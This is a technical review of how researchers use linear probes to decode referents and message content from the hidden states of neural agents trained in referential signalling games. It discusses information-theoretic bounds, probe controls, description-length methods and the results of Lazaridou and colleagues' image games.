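# Decoding referents and message content from the hidden states of agents that learn to communicate

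## How communicating agents are built and where a probe reads them

Emergent communication is signalling that arises between artificial agents because someone trains or evolves them on a task, without assigning meanings to the signals in advance. The agents are usually neural networks. A speaker sends a message, and a listener receives it and acts. The messages are noise at first. If the task rewards coordination and training goes well, the messages come to depend on what the speaker has observed, and the listener's actions come to depend on the messages. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Mortensen, 2024) dates the deep-learning branch of this research to 2016 and 2017. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau et al., 2024) surveys the field under its other common name.

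Researchers can study such a system from outside by recording which messages go with which objects. They can also look inside the networks, usually with a probe, which is a small classifier. After the agents have finished learning, researchers train the probe to predict some fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can recover an object's colour from the speaker's activations, those activations contain information about colour. But the speaker might use that information for vision or movement, or not use it at all, so a successful probe does not by itself identify a part of the network that exists for communicating.

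### From lanterns to referential games

The experiments descend from a 1969 example by the philosopher David Lewis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) retells it. A sexton knows whether the British soldiers are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and he puts zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry. Paul Revere sees only the lanterns, then goes home, warns people of an attack by land or warns them of an attack by sea. Both men want the warning to fit the facts. The meaning of each signal is arbitrary, and any other assignment would work as well if both men kept to it.

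Skyrms (2008) defines the game formally in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. Nature picks a state, the sender observes it and sends a signal, and the receiver observes only the signal and picks an act. States and acts are numbered so that each act is right for the state with the same number. A play $(s_i, m_j, a_k)$ gives both players a payoff of 1 if $i = k$ and 0 otherwise, regardless of the signal's index $j$. With three states, three signals and three acts, there are six perfect arrangements, one for each one-to-one pairing of signals with states.

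The players can also get stuck in imperfect arrangements. In what Skyrms calls a partial pooling equilibrium, the sender gives the same signal in states 2 and 3, the receiver responds with the single best guess, and neither can do better by changing alone. Simulated populations end up there often enough to matter. The sender has observed which of the two states holds, but its signal doesn't indicate which. The same thing happens in neural networks, which is one reason to examine their hidden states as well as their messages.

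In a referential game, the state is the identity of an object, the referent, and the listener has to find it. *ReferentialGym* (Denamganaï and Walker, 2020) catalogues the variants. The speaker may see only the target or all the candidates, the message may be one symbol or a sequence, and the listener may or may not be able to reply. The listener usually picks from a set, though in some versions it has to reconstruct the object. The version in *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) is convenient to follow in detail because its designers also probed it. Its speaker sees only the target, can send several symbols, and gets no reply.

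Suppose the target is a car. In the symbolic form of the game, the speaker receives a list of 573 ones and zeros instead of a picture, each marking whether the object has some attribute, such as having wheels or being black. It sends the message "22 2 0". The numbers are arbitrary labels for symbols in an alphabet of up to 100, so symbol 22 is no closer to symbol 23 than to any other. The listener receives this message together with five objects, the car and four distractors from a stock of everyday concepts such as cats and sofas, so random guessing would succeed one time in five. Both agents get a reward of 1 if the listener picks the car and 0 otherwise.

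### Inside the speaker and the listener

The speaker consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the target $t$ into a vector $u$, which is 50 numbers long in the symbolic game. A single layer is enough for symbolic input, but for images Lazaridou and colleagues used an eight-layer convolutional network. The decoder is an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal state at every step. Starting from $u$, it assigns a probability to each symbol in the alphabet, samples one, and updates its state. It repeats this until it produces a special stop symbol or reaches the length limit.

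The listener has its own encoder, similar in design but with separate weights, and applies it to every candidate. A second LSTM takes in the message symbol by symbol and ends with a vector $z$. The listener then takes the dot product of $z$ with each candidate's vector $u_c$ (multiply matching entries, add up the results) and converts the scores to probabilities:

$$p(c) = \frac{\exp(z \cdot u_c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(z \cdot u_{c'})}$$

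During training it samples from these probabilities. In tests it takes the candidate with the highest one.

Learning is awkward because symbols are discrete. A network normally learns by passing small corrections backwards through its own computations, and no small correction leads from symbol 22 to symbol 10. As Mortensen notes, designers therefore add a technique such as REINFORCE, which needs only the reward. For one round, the quantity to increase is

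$$R \left( \sum_{l} \log p(m_l \mid m_{<l}, u) + \log p(t' \mid z, U) \right)$$

where $m_l$ is the $l$-th symbol of the message, $t'$ is the listener's choice, $U$ is the set of encoded candidates and $R$ is the reward. After a win, $R$ is 1, and the update makes the symbols just sent and the choice just made more probable. After a loss the whole expression is zero and teaches nothing, though a separate term keeps both agents varied enough to go on exploring. No term refers to wheels or colours. If a probe later finds colour in $u$, either the pressure of the game put it there or it simply passed through from the input.

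Some designs use the same parts for speaking and listening. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) train populations in which every agent does both. Each agent has one encoder for objects and one for symbols. As speaker, it favours a symbol whose vector is close to the target's and far from those of the other objects in the scene. As listener, it picks the object whose vector best matches the symbol it received. It uses all of its learned weights in both roles. Whether an agent has a separate part for speaking can therefore depend on its design. The 2018 speaker has a message decoder because its designers included one, whereas the 2026 agents cannot have one.

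### Input, hidden state and message

The input is the attribute list or the pixels that the experimenter feeds to an agent. The hidden state is the network's internal activity between its input and its output, which includes $u$, $z$ and the running states of the two LSTMs. The message is the string of symbols that passes between the agents. The three can differ considerably in content. When Lazaridou and colleagues limited messages to two symbols, the speaker used 31 distinct messages for 363 training concepts, about eleven concepts to a message, and the listener still chose correctly 92 per cent of the time. Most of the information that distinguishes concepts sharing a message is in the input but not in the message. Finding out how much of it remains in $u$ requires examining $u$ itself.

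There is a constraint on the possible answers. The target affects $u$, $u$ affects the message $m$, and $m$ affects $z$, with no side routes. For any chain of this kind the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(t; z) \le I(t; m) \le I(t; u)$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Each processing step can lose information about the target but cannot add any. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applies the inequality to successive layers of one network, and it also holds for two networks joined by a message. The inequality also implies that the same probe result means different things depending on where the probe reads.

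| Where the researcher attaches the probe | What that state depends on | What it means if the probe recovers a property of the referent |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker's encoder ($u$) | The target | The speaker has extracted the property, and may or may not send it |
| Speaker's decoder | $u$ and the symbols sent so far | The property is still available while the message is under construction |
| The message | The decoder's choices | The property has reached the channel |
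| Listener's message encoding ($z$) | The message | The listener has retained the property from the message |
| Listener's state after comparing candidates | The message and the candidates | The listener's state reflects the property, which may come from a candidate instead of the message |

The most informative comparison is between the first row and the third. A property that a researcher can decode from $u$ but not from the messages is one that the speaker encodes but does not communicate. Lazaridou and colleagues found the object's position in $u$ even in games where position was of little use for communication. The last row needs more care because, once the listener has combined the message with the candidates, a probe that recovers "red" may be detecting the colour of the object the listener has in view, which would be there whether or not the message concerned colour. In the 2018 listener,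 this final stage consists of only five scores, so a probe there can recover little more than which object the listener favours. A probe can recover more from listeners with further layers after the message is compared with the candidates.

### Training and scoring a probe

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, and the comparison holds in one important respect: taking the reading must leave the network as it was. The researcher freezes the trained agents, runs them on many inputs, and stores the hidden state $h$ for each, along with a label that the researcher already knows, such as the colour of the target. The probe is then

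$$\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each possible label and turns the sums into probabilities. Only $W$ and $b$ change during its training. The fitting problem is convex, so the probe cannot get trapped in a poor local solution.

The probe is restricted to weighted sums because a powerful enough classifier could work out colour from raw pixels, and its success would then reveal little about the network. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph would let someone recognise the lion in time to escape. A linear probe measures whether a network has put a property into a form that a very simple classifier can use.

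For their image games, Lazaridou and colleagues generated 4,000 pictures of single objects in eight colours and five shapes, varying the object's location and the floor colour. They trained four linear probes on $u$, one each for object colour, shape, position (with each coordinate divided into three bins) and floor colour. They scored the probes by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. A probe tested on its own training examples could score well by memorising them.

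A probe's accuracy is only informative when compared with what guessing would achieve. With five equally common shapes, guessing gets 20 per cent. With eight colours it gets about 12 per cent, which is the baseline the paper gives. But in one variant of the game the researchers cut the colours to five, which would presumably raise the baseline to 20 per cent, although the paper lists 12 for every variant. The baseline is higher still when the classes are unequal. If 60 per cent of the targets were red, a probe that always answered "red" would score 60 per cent without using the hidden state.

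A stricter baseline is the same network before any training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe's error from 8 per cent to 2. Good decoding from a trained speaker is weak evidence that it learned anything from the game, unless an untrained speaker does clearly worse. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews both kinds of baseline and cautions that a probe can detect information the network never uses.

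### What researchers try to decode

The referent is the most common target, and most early work studied it through the symbols. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, instead examined the agents' internal representations of the images. The same procedure can be applied to anything a researcher can label. When agents act in a simulated world, researchers can try to decode the task state, such as where things are or whether a predator is near. They can also try to decode facts about the other agent, especially its intent. In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, two agents start in a shared zone of a nine-by-seven grid and head for separate goals at the ends of three corridors. The target is one agent's intent, decoded from the other's hidden state. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) trained recurrent agents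 to cook with a range of partners in a simulated kitchen and probed the agents' hidden states for each partner's ability at the task.

Agents like these act over many steps, and their recurrent state carries memory from each step to the next. A researcher can therefore apply the probe at every step and see when information arrives. But the results are harder to interpret, because one vector mixes what the agent observes with what it remembers, what it has heard and what it is about to do. Conversations have the same effect. In *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* (2017), the listener can reply for as many turns as the pair needs, and its questions become more specific as the exchange goes on.

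A probe can also detect information without showing how the network arranges it. In localized coding, a few identifiable units carry the information; in distributed coding, it is spread over many units, none of which is enough alone. For example, suppose two units hold $c + n$ and $c - n$, where $c$ is the quantity of interest and $n$ is a large unrelated fluctuation. Either unit alone is a poor guide to $c$, but their sum is exactly $2c$. A linear probe finds this sum as easily as it would find a single unit holding $c$, so its accuracy is the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a researcher has to test units individually or in small groups.

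Layout matters because it bears on whether agents that pursue a goal develop a part specifically for communication, roughly one that is necessary for signalling but not for other behaviour. An ordinary referential game is poorly suited to testing this. *Emergent Communication in a Multi-Modal, Multi-Step Referential Game* points out that no earlier referential game had required any action other than speaking. Damage to $u$ would wreck the speaker's signalling, but with no other behaviour to compare, it would not show whether $u$ is specific to communication.

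Agents that move as well as signal allow a comparison between signalling and action, though the two are not always separate. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) describes 112 evolved agents that signal and move in safe conditions and in the presence of a predator. Some of them no longer move appropriately when the experimenters prevent them from hearing their own calls. In those agents, the signal sent to others also helps control the caller's own movement.

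## What successful decoding implies in theory

When two agents win a referential game far more often than chance, the speaker's hidden state must contain information about the target, because the listener learns about the target only through a message computed from that state. A probing result is therefore informative only if it shows more than the presence of this information.

### How much the success rate implies

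The data processing inequality implies that the message $m$ and the speaker's encoding $u$ must each carry at least as much information about the target as the listener's choice does.

Fano's inequality converts a success rate into an amount. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, state it for an unknown $V$ with $|\mathcal{V}|$ possible values and a guess $\hat{V}$ that is wrong with probability $P_e$:

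$$H(V \mid \hat{V}) \le H_2(P_e) + P_e \log_2(|\mathcal{V}| - 1)$$

The left side is the uncertainty about $V$ that remains for someone who knows the guess. That person could first ask whether the guess is right, and the yes-or-no answer would provide at most $H_2(P_e)$ bits. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $P_e$, they would also have to ask which other value is correct.

In one of their image games, Lazaridou and colleagues gave the listener 20 candidates, and the pair succeeded 93.7 per cent of the time. All 20 are equally likely before the message arrives, so the uncertainty is $\log_2 20 = 4.32$ bits. With $P_e = 0.063$, the right side of the inequality is $0.34 + 0.27 = 0.61$ bits. The listener's choice therefore carries at least $4.32 - 0.61 \approx 3.7$ bits about which candidate is the target, and the message and $u$ carry at least as much.

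This figure is conditional on the candidate set, since it measures how well the message separates the target from the 19 other images the listener sees. The speaker never sees those distractors, so the message carries at least 3.7 bits about the target overall, and possibly much more. The pair used 1,068 distinct messages for 3,000 training images, which allows up to about 10 bits.

The lower bound depends heavily on the number of candidates. In a version of the game with only two, the agents succeeded at almost the same rate, 93.2 per cent, but the lower bound is just 0.64 bits. Success rates alone are therefore a poor guide to how much speakers in different games must know.

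The success rate also does not show which properties make up the information, though it rules out some possibilities. The images show 40 combinations of colour and shape. If the distractors are drawn at random, a message that gave only the combination would win about 79 per cent of the time, because some distractors would share it. The agents won 93.7 per cent of the time, so their messages must have carried something else. But many kinds of message could achieve that rate, and this speaker's messages made little use of colour. A linear probe on $u$ recovered the object's position 95.3 per cent of the time and its colour only 24.7 per cent.

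The minimum amount of information that a message must carry is lower if the listener already knows part of the answer. *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019) describes a game in which the speaker sees an 8-bit number, the listener sees its last $k$ bits, and the listener has to output the whole number. The message must therefore carry at least $8 - k$ bits. As long as the listener lacked at least one bit, the messages of successful pairs stayed close to this minimum under all three training methods tested. Nothing in the argument similarly limits the information in the hidden state, so a speaker whose messages carry two bits may still have all eight in its hidden units.

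### Recovering the message from the speaker

The message can be decoded from the speaker's hidden units because the speaker computes the message from them. In the number game, the speaker maps its input to a small layer of hidden units, and a final linear layer with a softmax turns those into probabilities for 1,024 symbols. This final layer has exactly the form of a linear probe, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$. After training, the speaker always sends the most probable symbol, so a probe with the same weights predicts the symbol perfectly.

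Decoding the message is slightly less trivial with an LSTM speaker. If the speaker picks the most probable symbol at every step, $u$ determines the whole message, but computing the fifth symbol from $u$ takes five decoder steps, which a linear probe cannot in general reproduce. The fifth symbol is much easier to decode with a probe on the decoder's state just before the speaker produces it.

Lazaridou and colleagues' speaker samples its symbols during training, so the message depends partly on chance, which limits how well a probe on $u$ can predict it. If the most probable symbol has a probability of 0.7 for some input, no probe on $u$ can predict the symbol more than 70 per cent of the time for that input. For a message of ten symbols at 0.9 each, even a perfect probe would get the whole string right only about 35 per cent of the time. The decoder's later states can contain the outcome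 of each earlier draw, because the decoder takes in each symbol after drawing it. Sampling does not affect the lower bound on information about the target, provided that the success rate was measured with symbols chosen in the same way, sampled or not, as for the states under study.

Any network that emits symbols has a state that determines those symbols, just as any network that steers has a state that determines its turns. Recovering the message from the speaker's state with a probe therefore confirms the network's architecture, but is not evidence of a component that exists for signalling.

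In *The Grammar of Emergent Languages*, van der Wal, de Boer and colleagues (2020) trained agents in nine configurations of message length and vocabulary, three times each. All 27 runs used the same visual network, pretrained and then frozen, so a probe on that network would give the same answer for all 27 languages.

### Present and readable

The argument so far gives a minimum for what $u$ contains, but there is also an argument that $u$ contains nearly everything. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument about BERT, a language model that turns each word of a sentence into a vector that depends on the context. If no two sentences ever produce the same vectors, the vectors identify the sentence, so anything that can be worked out from the sentence can in principle be worked out from them. The vectors then contain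 exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. The assumption is mild because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors.

The same reasoning applies to a speaker that looks at images. If every image produces a slightly different $u$, then $u$ contains information about the object's colour, the floor colour and everything else in the picture, whether or not the game rewarded any of it. The hidden state therefore contains information about almost any $X$ in the input.

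Hidden states can contain the same information but differ in how hard it is to extract. Suppose two units each take the value $+1$ or $-1$, independently and equally often, and the researcher wants to know whether they agree. The two values together determine the answer, so the state contains one full bit about it. Yet the best-fitting linear probe does no better than guessing, because no weighted sum of the two values is correlated with the answer. If another layer multiplies the two values, a linear probe on the product is right every time, even though the layer has added no information.

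Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give this a formal treatment. They fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader may use, and define the usable information from $X$ to $Y$ as

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the smallest average log-loss that any predictor in the family achieves when it sees $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the smallest it achieves without seeing $X$. If the family contains every possible predictor, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. If it contains only linear classifiers, the difference is the information an ideally trained linear probe could extract. The motivating example is an intercepted message in cipher, which has high mutual information with the enemy's plans but is useless to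 a reader without the computing power to break it.

Computation, such as decryption, can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses the same measure to test datasets, states more carefully that the inequality still holds, because processing makes existing information easier to use without creating new information.

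In communicating agents, a linear probe may therefore score higher on the listener's encoding $z$ than on the speaker's $u$, even though $z$ cannot contain more information about the target. A linear probe on $u$ may also fail to reach the 3.7 bits in the worked example, which are a lower bound on mutual information. The rest of the speaker followed by the listener is a readout that does reach this bound, but it consists of two LSTMs and a comparison with the candidates.

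### How strong a probe should be

A more flexible probe extracts more, but at some point its success begins to reflect what the probe itself has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained a probe to predict parts of speech from ELMo, an earlier language model with context-dependent word vectors. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict those tags, which it could do only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They call the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real tags and on the random ones its selectivity.

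A linear probe reached 97.2 per cent on the real tags and 71.2 per cent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent on the real tags but also 92.8 per cent on the random ones, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the most common way of restraining probes at the time, did not help consistently. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy than its second but worse selectivity, so measuring selectivity could also reverse a conclusion about which layer was better.

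Pimentel and colleagues reject the reasoning behind this. A probe that assigns a probability $q(t \mid r)$ to label $t$ given representation $r$ has some average log-loss $H_q(T \mid R)$ on the data, and

$$I(T; R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Every probe underestimates the information present in a representation, and a better probe underestimates it by less. If the aim is to measure that information, it makes no sense to limit the probe. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that has "learned the task" and a representation that encodes the answer. Proponents of this view also object to the random labels used in control tasks. The ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table, so rewarding selectivity means rewarding probes that are bad at memorising, even though memory is part of knowing a language.

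Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show why this advice is hard to follow. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, on part-of-speech tagging in eleven languages. For each, they trained 50 multi-layer probes and kept the best. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as the fixed ones, since the word can be recovered from them. But the estimate for BERT was lower in six languages, because even the best of 50 probes was imperfect and the data were finite. They conclude that researchers should stop arguing about probe size and define "ease of extraction" properly, and note that Xu and colleagues may already have done so.

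They are right that a stronger probe is better for showing that information is present, but by their own theorem that claim is nearly empty. Most people who probe a speaker want to know what the rest of the system could plausibly use, so the probe should resemble the component that takes the hidden state as input. Lazaridou and colleagues' listener uses $z$ only by taking its dot product with each candidate's vector. A linear probe is therefore a fair model of how the listener uses $z$, and the listener has no direct way to act on a property of the target that only a deep probe can find there. The speaker's $u$ goes into an LSTM, so a failed linear probe of $u$ is much weaker evidence that the LSTM can't use the property.

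*Probing via Prompting* (2022) inadvertently showed a further weakness of control tasks. Its probe, which works by prompting a language model, scored 74.48 per cent on random tags, even though other tests indicated that the probe itself learned little. The representation can contribute to success on random labels, which Hewitt and Liang had attributed to the probe alone. If the representation makes each word easy to identify, the probe has little left to learn.

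In emergent communication this problem is likely to be worse, because the worlds are so small. A vocabulary has thousands of words, whereas the image games have 40 combinations of colour and shape. If each combination were given a random label, a linear probe on a good visual encoding might easily memorise the list, and selectivity would be low however well the speaker represented colour. The control has to match the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes on language-model states to predict whether transplanting them will succeed. States from early in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 for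 one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1. For agents that act over many steps, the time step is an obvious shortcut of the same kind.

### Counting the effort as well as the score

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how many bits it would take to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states, including the bits needed to convey the probe. This avoids having to choose a probe size.

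In the simpler of their two methods, Alice has the states and labels and Bob has only the states. Alice sends the first 0.1 per cent of the labels uncompressed. Both then train the same probe on that portion, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this, roughly doubling the data each time, until Bob has all the labels. If the states make the property obvious, the probe predicts well after a few examples and Alice sends few bits in total. A probe that has to memorise predicts poorly for a long time, so every early portion takes many bits to send.

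Description length can favour real tags over random ones even when accuracy does the opposite. At ELMo's lowest layer, where the vectors do not yet depend on context, a large probe scored 96.3 per cent on random tags and 93.7 per cent on real ones. The random tag depends only on the word, while the real tag also depends on the sentence, which this layer does not represent. Accuracy alone would therefore suggest that the layer encodes noise better than grammar. In Voita and Titov's other method, which includes the probe's weights directly in the description length, the random tags needed 267 kilobits and the real ones 163. Across ten probe designs, accuracy ranked the random tags higher in eight, and description length did so in none.

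Description length also distinguishes trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. When Voita and Titov replaced ELMo's upper layers with random weights, accuracy on parts of speech fell only from 97.8 to 95.7 per cent, but description length rose from 192 to 294 kilobits. The randomised model kept its trained word vectors, so a fully untrained network would presumably do worse. Description length is also practical for agents, whose test sets often hold only a few thousand examples, because it needs only an ordinary probe and several rounds of training.

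### Correlated labels

None of these methods distinguishes between correlated variables. Suppose an agent flees and calls whenever a predator is near. A probe that recovers "predator near" may be detecting a visual signal, the command to flee or the preparation of the call. It would pass every test described so far, because the information is present and easy to decode.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of the probe in *Beyond Decodability*. Their encoding probe uses regression to predict the hidden state from a set of known features. They then remove one feature, refit, and measure how much more of the state's variation goes unexplained. A feature that merely correlates with another adds nothing once the other is in the model. Because all the features are used to explain the same activations, their contributions are on one scale, unlike the accuracies of separate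 probes.

They tried this on wav2vec2, a network that processes recorded speech. Ordinary probes on its basic version identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent. In the encoding probe, however, speech sounds accounted for more of the hidden state than the speaker's identity did. The contrast was sharper in a version they had retrained to recognise voices. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from its top layers well above baseline, but those sounds contributed almost nothing to the activations.

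For an agent that moves and signals, the features could be what it sees, what it has heard, its next movement and its next signal. An encoding probe would then show whether "predator near" explains anything in the hidden state beyond what the movement and the signal explain, but not whether the agent needs that information. Shen and colleagues state that the method is observational and that rankings depend partly on how richly the researcher describes each feature. A feature that explains little of the variance can also matter a great deal to behaviour.

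### Untrained agents, silent agents and single agents

Three further controls vary the agents instead of the probe. One applies the probe to an untrained network. Lazaridou and colleagues found that even untrained speakers, whose listeners did no better than chance, produced somewhat similar messages for similar objects. Networks tend to map similar inputs to similar outputs, so some of the structure in a trained speaker's messages may not come from playing the game. If a probe does clearly better on the trained agent, training made the difference, but it may have improved the agent's perception rather than its communication.

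To separate the effects of communication from those of the rest of the task, a researcher can train agents on the same task without a channel, or with one that delivers only noise. If a probe finds the predator's location equally well in agents that could not signal, the demands of perception and movement are enough to explain its presence, and the original result gives no reason to credit communication. This control is useful only when the agents have something to learn besides communication. In a referential game with 20 candidates, a listener without messages cannot do better than chance, which is 5 per cent, and the speaker gets no useful feedback, so the control is effectively the same as the comparison with untrained agents.

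A single-agent baseline gives one network all the observations and has it do the whole task. It can rule out the explanation that the variable would appear in any competent solver, with or without a partner. Researchers who study language models that exchange hidden states also need this baseline, because an apparent gain from communication may come from extra computation. Neither this baseline nor the one without a channel matches the communicating pair perfectly. Removing the channel changes how hard the task is, and a single agent with twice the observations faces a different problem from either member of a pair. A positive comparison shows that communication changed what the agents represent, but not whether any part of the network specialises in communication.

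### From present to dedicated

The claims that people base on a successful probe form a ladder, and each rung needs evidence that the one below does not supply.

| Claim about a variable in the hidden state | What it means | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The state carries information about the variable | Success in the game, for the target; any probe that beats guessing on held-out data |
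| Easily read out | A simple reader can extract it | A linear probe that beats an untrained network and suitable control labels; a short description length |
| Used | Some behaviour depends on it | Changing or removing the information changes what the agent does |
| Used for communication | Sending a message, or responding to one, depends on it | The change affects signalling or the response to signals |
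| Used only for communication | No other behaviour depends on it | The same change leaves movement, perception and the rest of the task intact |

Most probing of emergent communication has addressed basic questions. Van der Wal and colleagues review studies that used probes to find which concepts an agent's visual representations capture, which properties of the input its messages retain best, and whether agents talk about their own objects. These are reasonable questions, and a good probe with good controls can answer them.

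A network does not necessarily use the information that a probe can easily read out of it, though readers often assume without noticing that it does. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this assumption in a language model that answers true-or-false questions. The researchers broke the model's activations into a large set of features, then ranked the features by how heavily a linear probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answers far more often than removing the same number that mattered only to the probe. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's output but left the model's behaviour as it was. A probe's weights therefore do not show which features the network relies on, and only an intervention on the network can establish that.

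Even when information reaches the message, the listener may not use it. Kharitonov and colleagues tested a version of their number game in which the listener already sees all eight bits. The speaker's messages still carried considerable information about the number, but the listener performed just as well when the researchers shuffled the messages between inputs, so it had been ignoring them. A classifier trained on those messages, or a probe on the speaker's hidden units, would have decoded information about the number even though the agents were not communicating.

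The idea of a dedicated component, a part of the network that sending or receiving depends on but other behaviour does not, belongs on the last rung. It is a claim about modularity, which can be structural or functional, and networks often have one kind without the other. A network is structurally modular if its units form groups with many connections inside each group and few between them. It is functionally modular if different parts serve different behaviours, so that damage to one part impairs one behaviour and spares the others. Structural modularity can be identified from the connections alone, but identifying functional modularity requires disturbing the network and observing more than one behaviour.

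A dedicated component is a functional module but need not be a structural one. In a fully connected recurrent network with no visible divisions, it could be a single direction in activation space, meaning a weighted combination of all the units, that affects only the signal. Such a component would be dedicated even though it is distributed. Conversely, one unit might drive both the alarm call and the escape, in which case the code would be localized but not dedicated. An agent might also keep two copies of the same fact, one that feeds its signals and one that feeds its movements, and a probe trained on the whole hidden state would return a single high score for both.

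"Only" also depends on what the experimenter measures. If an agent can signal, move and eat, but a researcher silences a unit and checks just signalling and movement, the unit may still matter for eating.

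## What speakers and listeners encode about the referent

The pictures in an image game show colour and position, so we would expect to find both in a speaker's hidden state. A more informative test is to change the game and see whether the hidden state changes too. Lazaridou and colleagues did this with four versions of their image game, A to D, using the same speaker design and the same linear probes on the speaker's encoding $u$ in each.

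### Four versions of one game

The listener picks the target from 20 images in game A and from two in the other games. In A and B, both agents see the same picture of the target. In C and D, the listener's picture shows the object in a different place, so knowing where the speaker saw it doesn't help. Game D also uses only five of the eight colours, to match the five shapes, so colour and shape are about equally useful for identifying the target.

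| Game | Candidates | Distinct messages | Success on new images (%) | Probe: position (%) | Probe: shape (%) | Probe: object colour (%) | Probe: floor colour (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 1,068 | 93.6 | 95.3 | 90.2 | 24.7 | 36.4 |
| B | 2 | 13 | 93.4 | 88.6 | 41.2 | 63.8 | 45.4 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 85.7 | 85.9 | 43.5 | 65.8 | 43.8 |
| D | 2 | 5 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 47.1 | 82.0 | 42.3 |
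| Guessing, as the paper lists it | | | | 20.0 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 33.0 |

Games A and B use the same pictures and differ only in the number of candidates. Shape is easy to decode from the speaker in game A and hard in game B, while the reverse is true for colour. Both encoders started from random weights, so the pictures alone can't explain the difference. These results call for caution because training was unstable, some runs never converged, and the paper doesn't report the spread across runs. However, Lazaridou and colleagues report that the kind of code that emerged depended mostly on the game.

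They also calculated how often a listener would win if it had perfect information about certain properties of the target, ruled out every candidate that differed, and guessed among the rest. In game A, a listener given only position would win 69.3 per cent of the time, and one given position and shape would win 92.1 per cent, close to the agents' own 93.6. Position and shape, which the probes recover well, would therefore be nearly enough to explain the agents' success. The beginnings of the messages varied with the object's horizontal coordinate and the endings with its vertical coordinate, so the messages encoded position.

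In game D, the five messages sort the objects only by colour. But a linear probe recovers the object's position from $u$ 89.4 per cent of the time, so the speaker encodes position without communicating it. This is probably due to the speaker's convolutional network rather than to training on the game. A convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image and keeps the results in their spatial arrangement, so position information is preserved unless later layers discard it, and nothing in game D rewards discarding it. Probing an untrained speaker would test this explanation, but Lazaridou and colleagues report no such baseline.

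Shape, by contrast, would have helped the listener in game D. A listener with perfect knowledge of colour and shape would win 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.6 per cent for colour alone. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that agents can communicate about a property only if they manage to separate it from the others in the image, and the probe's 47.1 per cent for shape is consistent with that. The causation could also run the other way, with the encoder representing shape poorly because no message ever depended on it. In game A, where the listener chooses from 20 candidates, shape is easy to decode from the same architecture.

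### When the messages beat the probe

For game D, the probe identifies the colour from $u$ only 82.0 per cent of the time, which looks wrong at first. According to the paper, the five messages sort the objects perfectly by colour, and the agents' success rate of 89.9 per cent fits this. A random distractor shares the target's colour one time in five, and the listener then has to guess, so agents that communicate only colour should win $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$ of the games. Anyone who knew the code could therefore name the colour from the message every time, so the colour must also be recoverable from $u$.

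The two figures may be based on different pictures, since the paper doesn't specify which ones the researchers used for either. The 12 per cent baseline for colour in game D would make sense if they ran the probe on all 4,000 pictures, three-eighths of which showed colours this speaker had never seen in training. A probe that was always right about the five familiar colours and right half the time about the other three would then score 81 per cent. But the researchers could also have carried the 12 per cent over from the other games.

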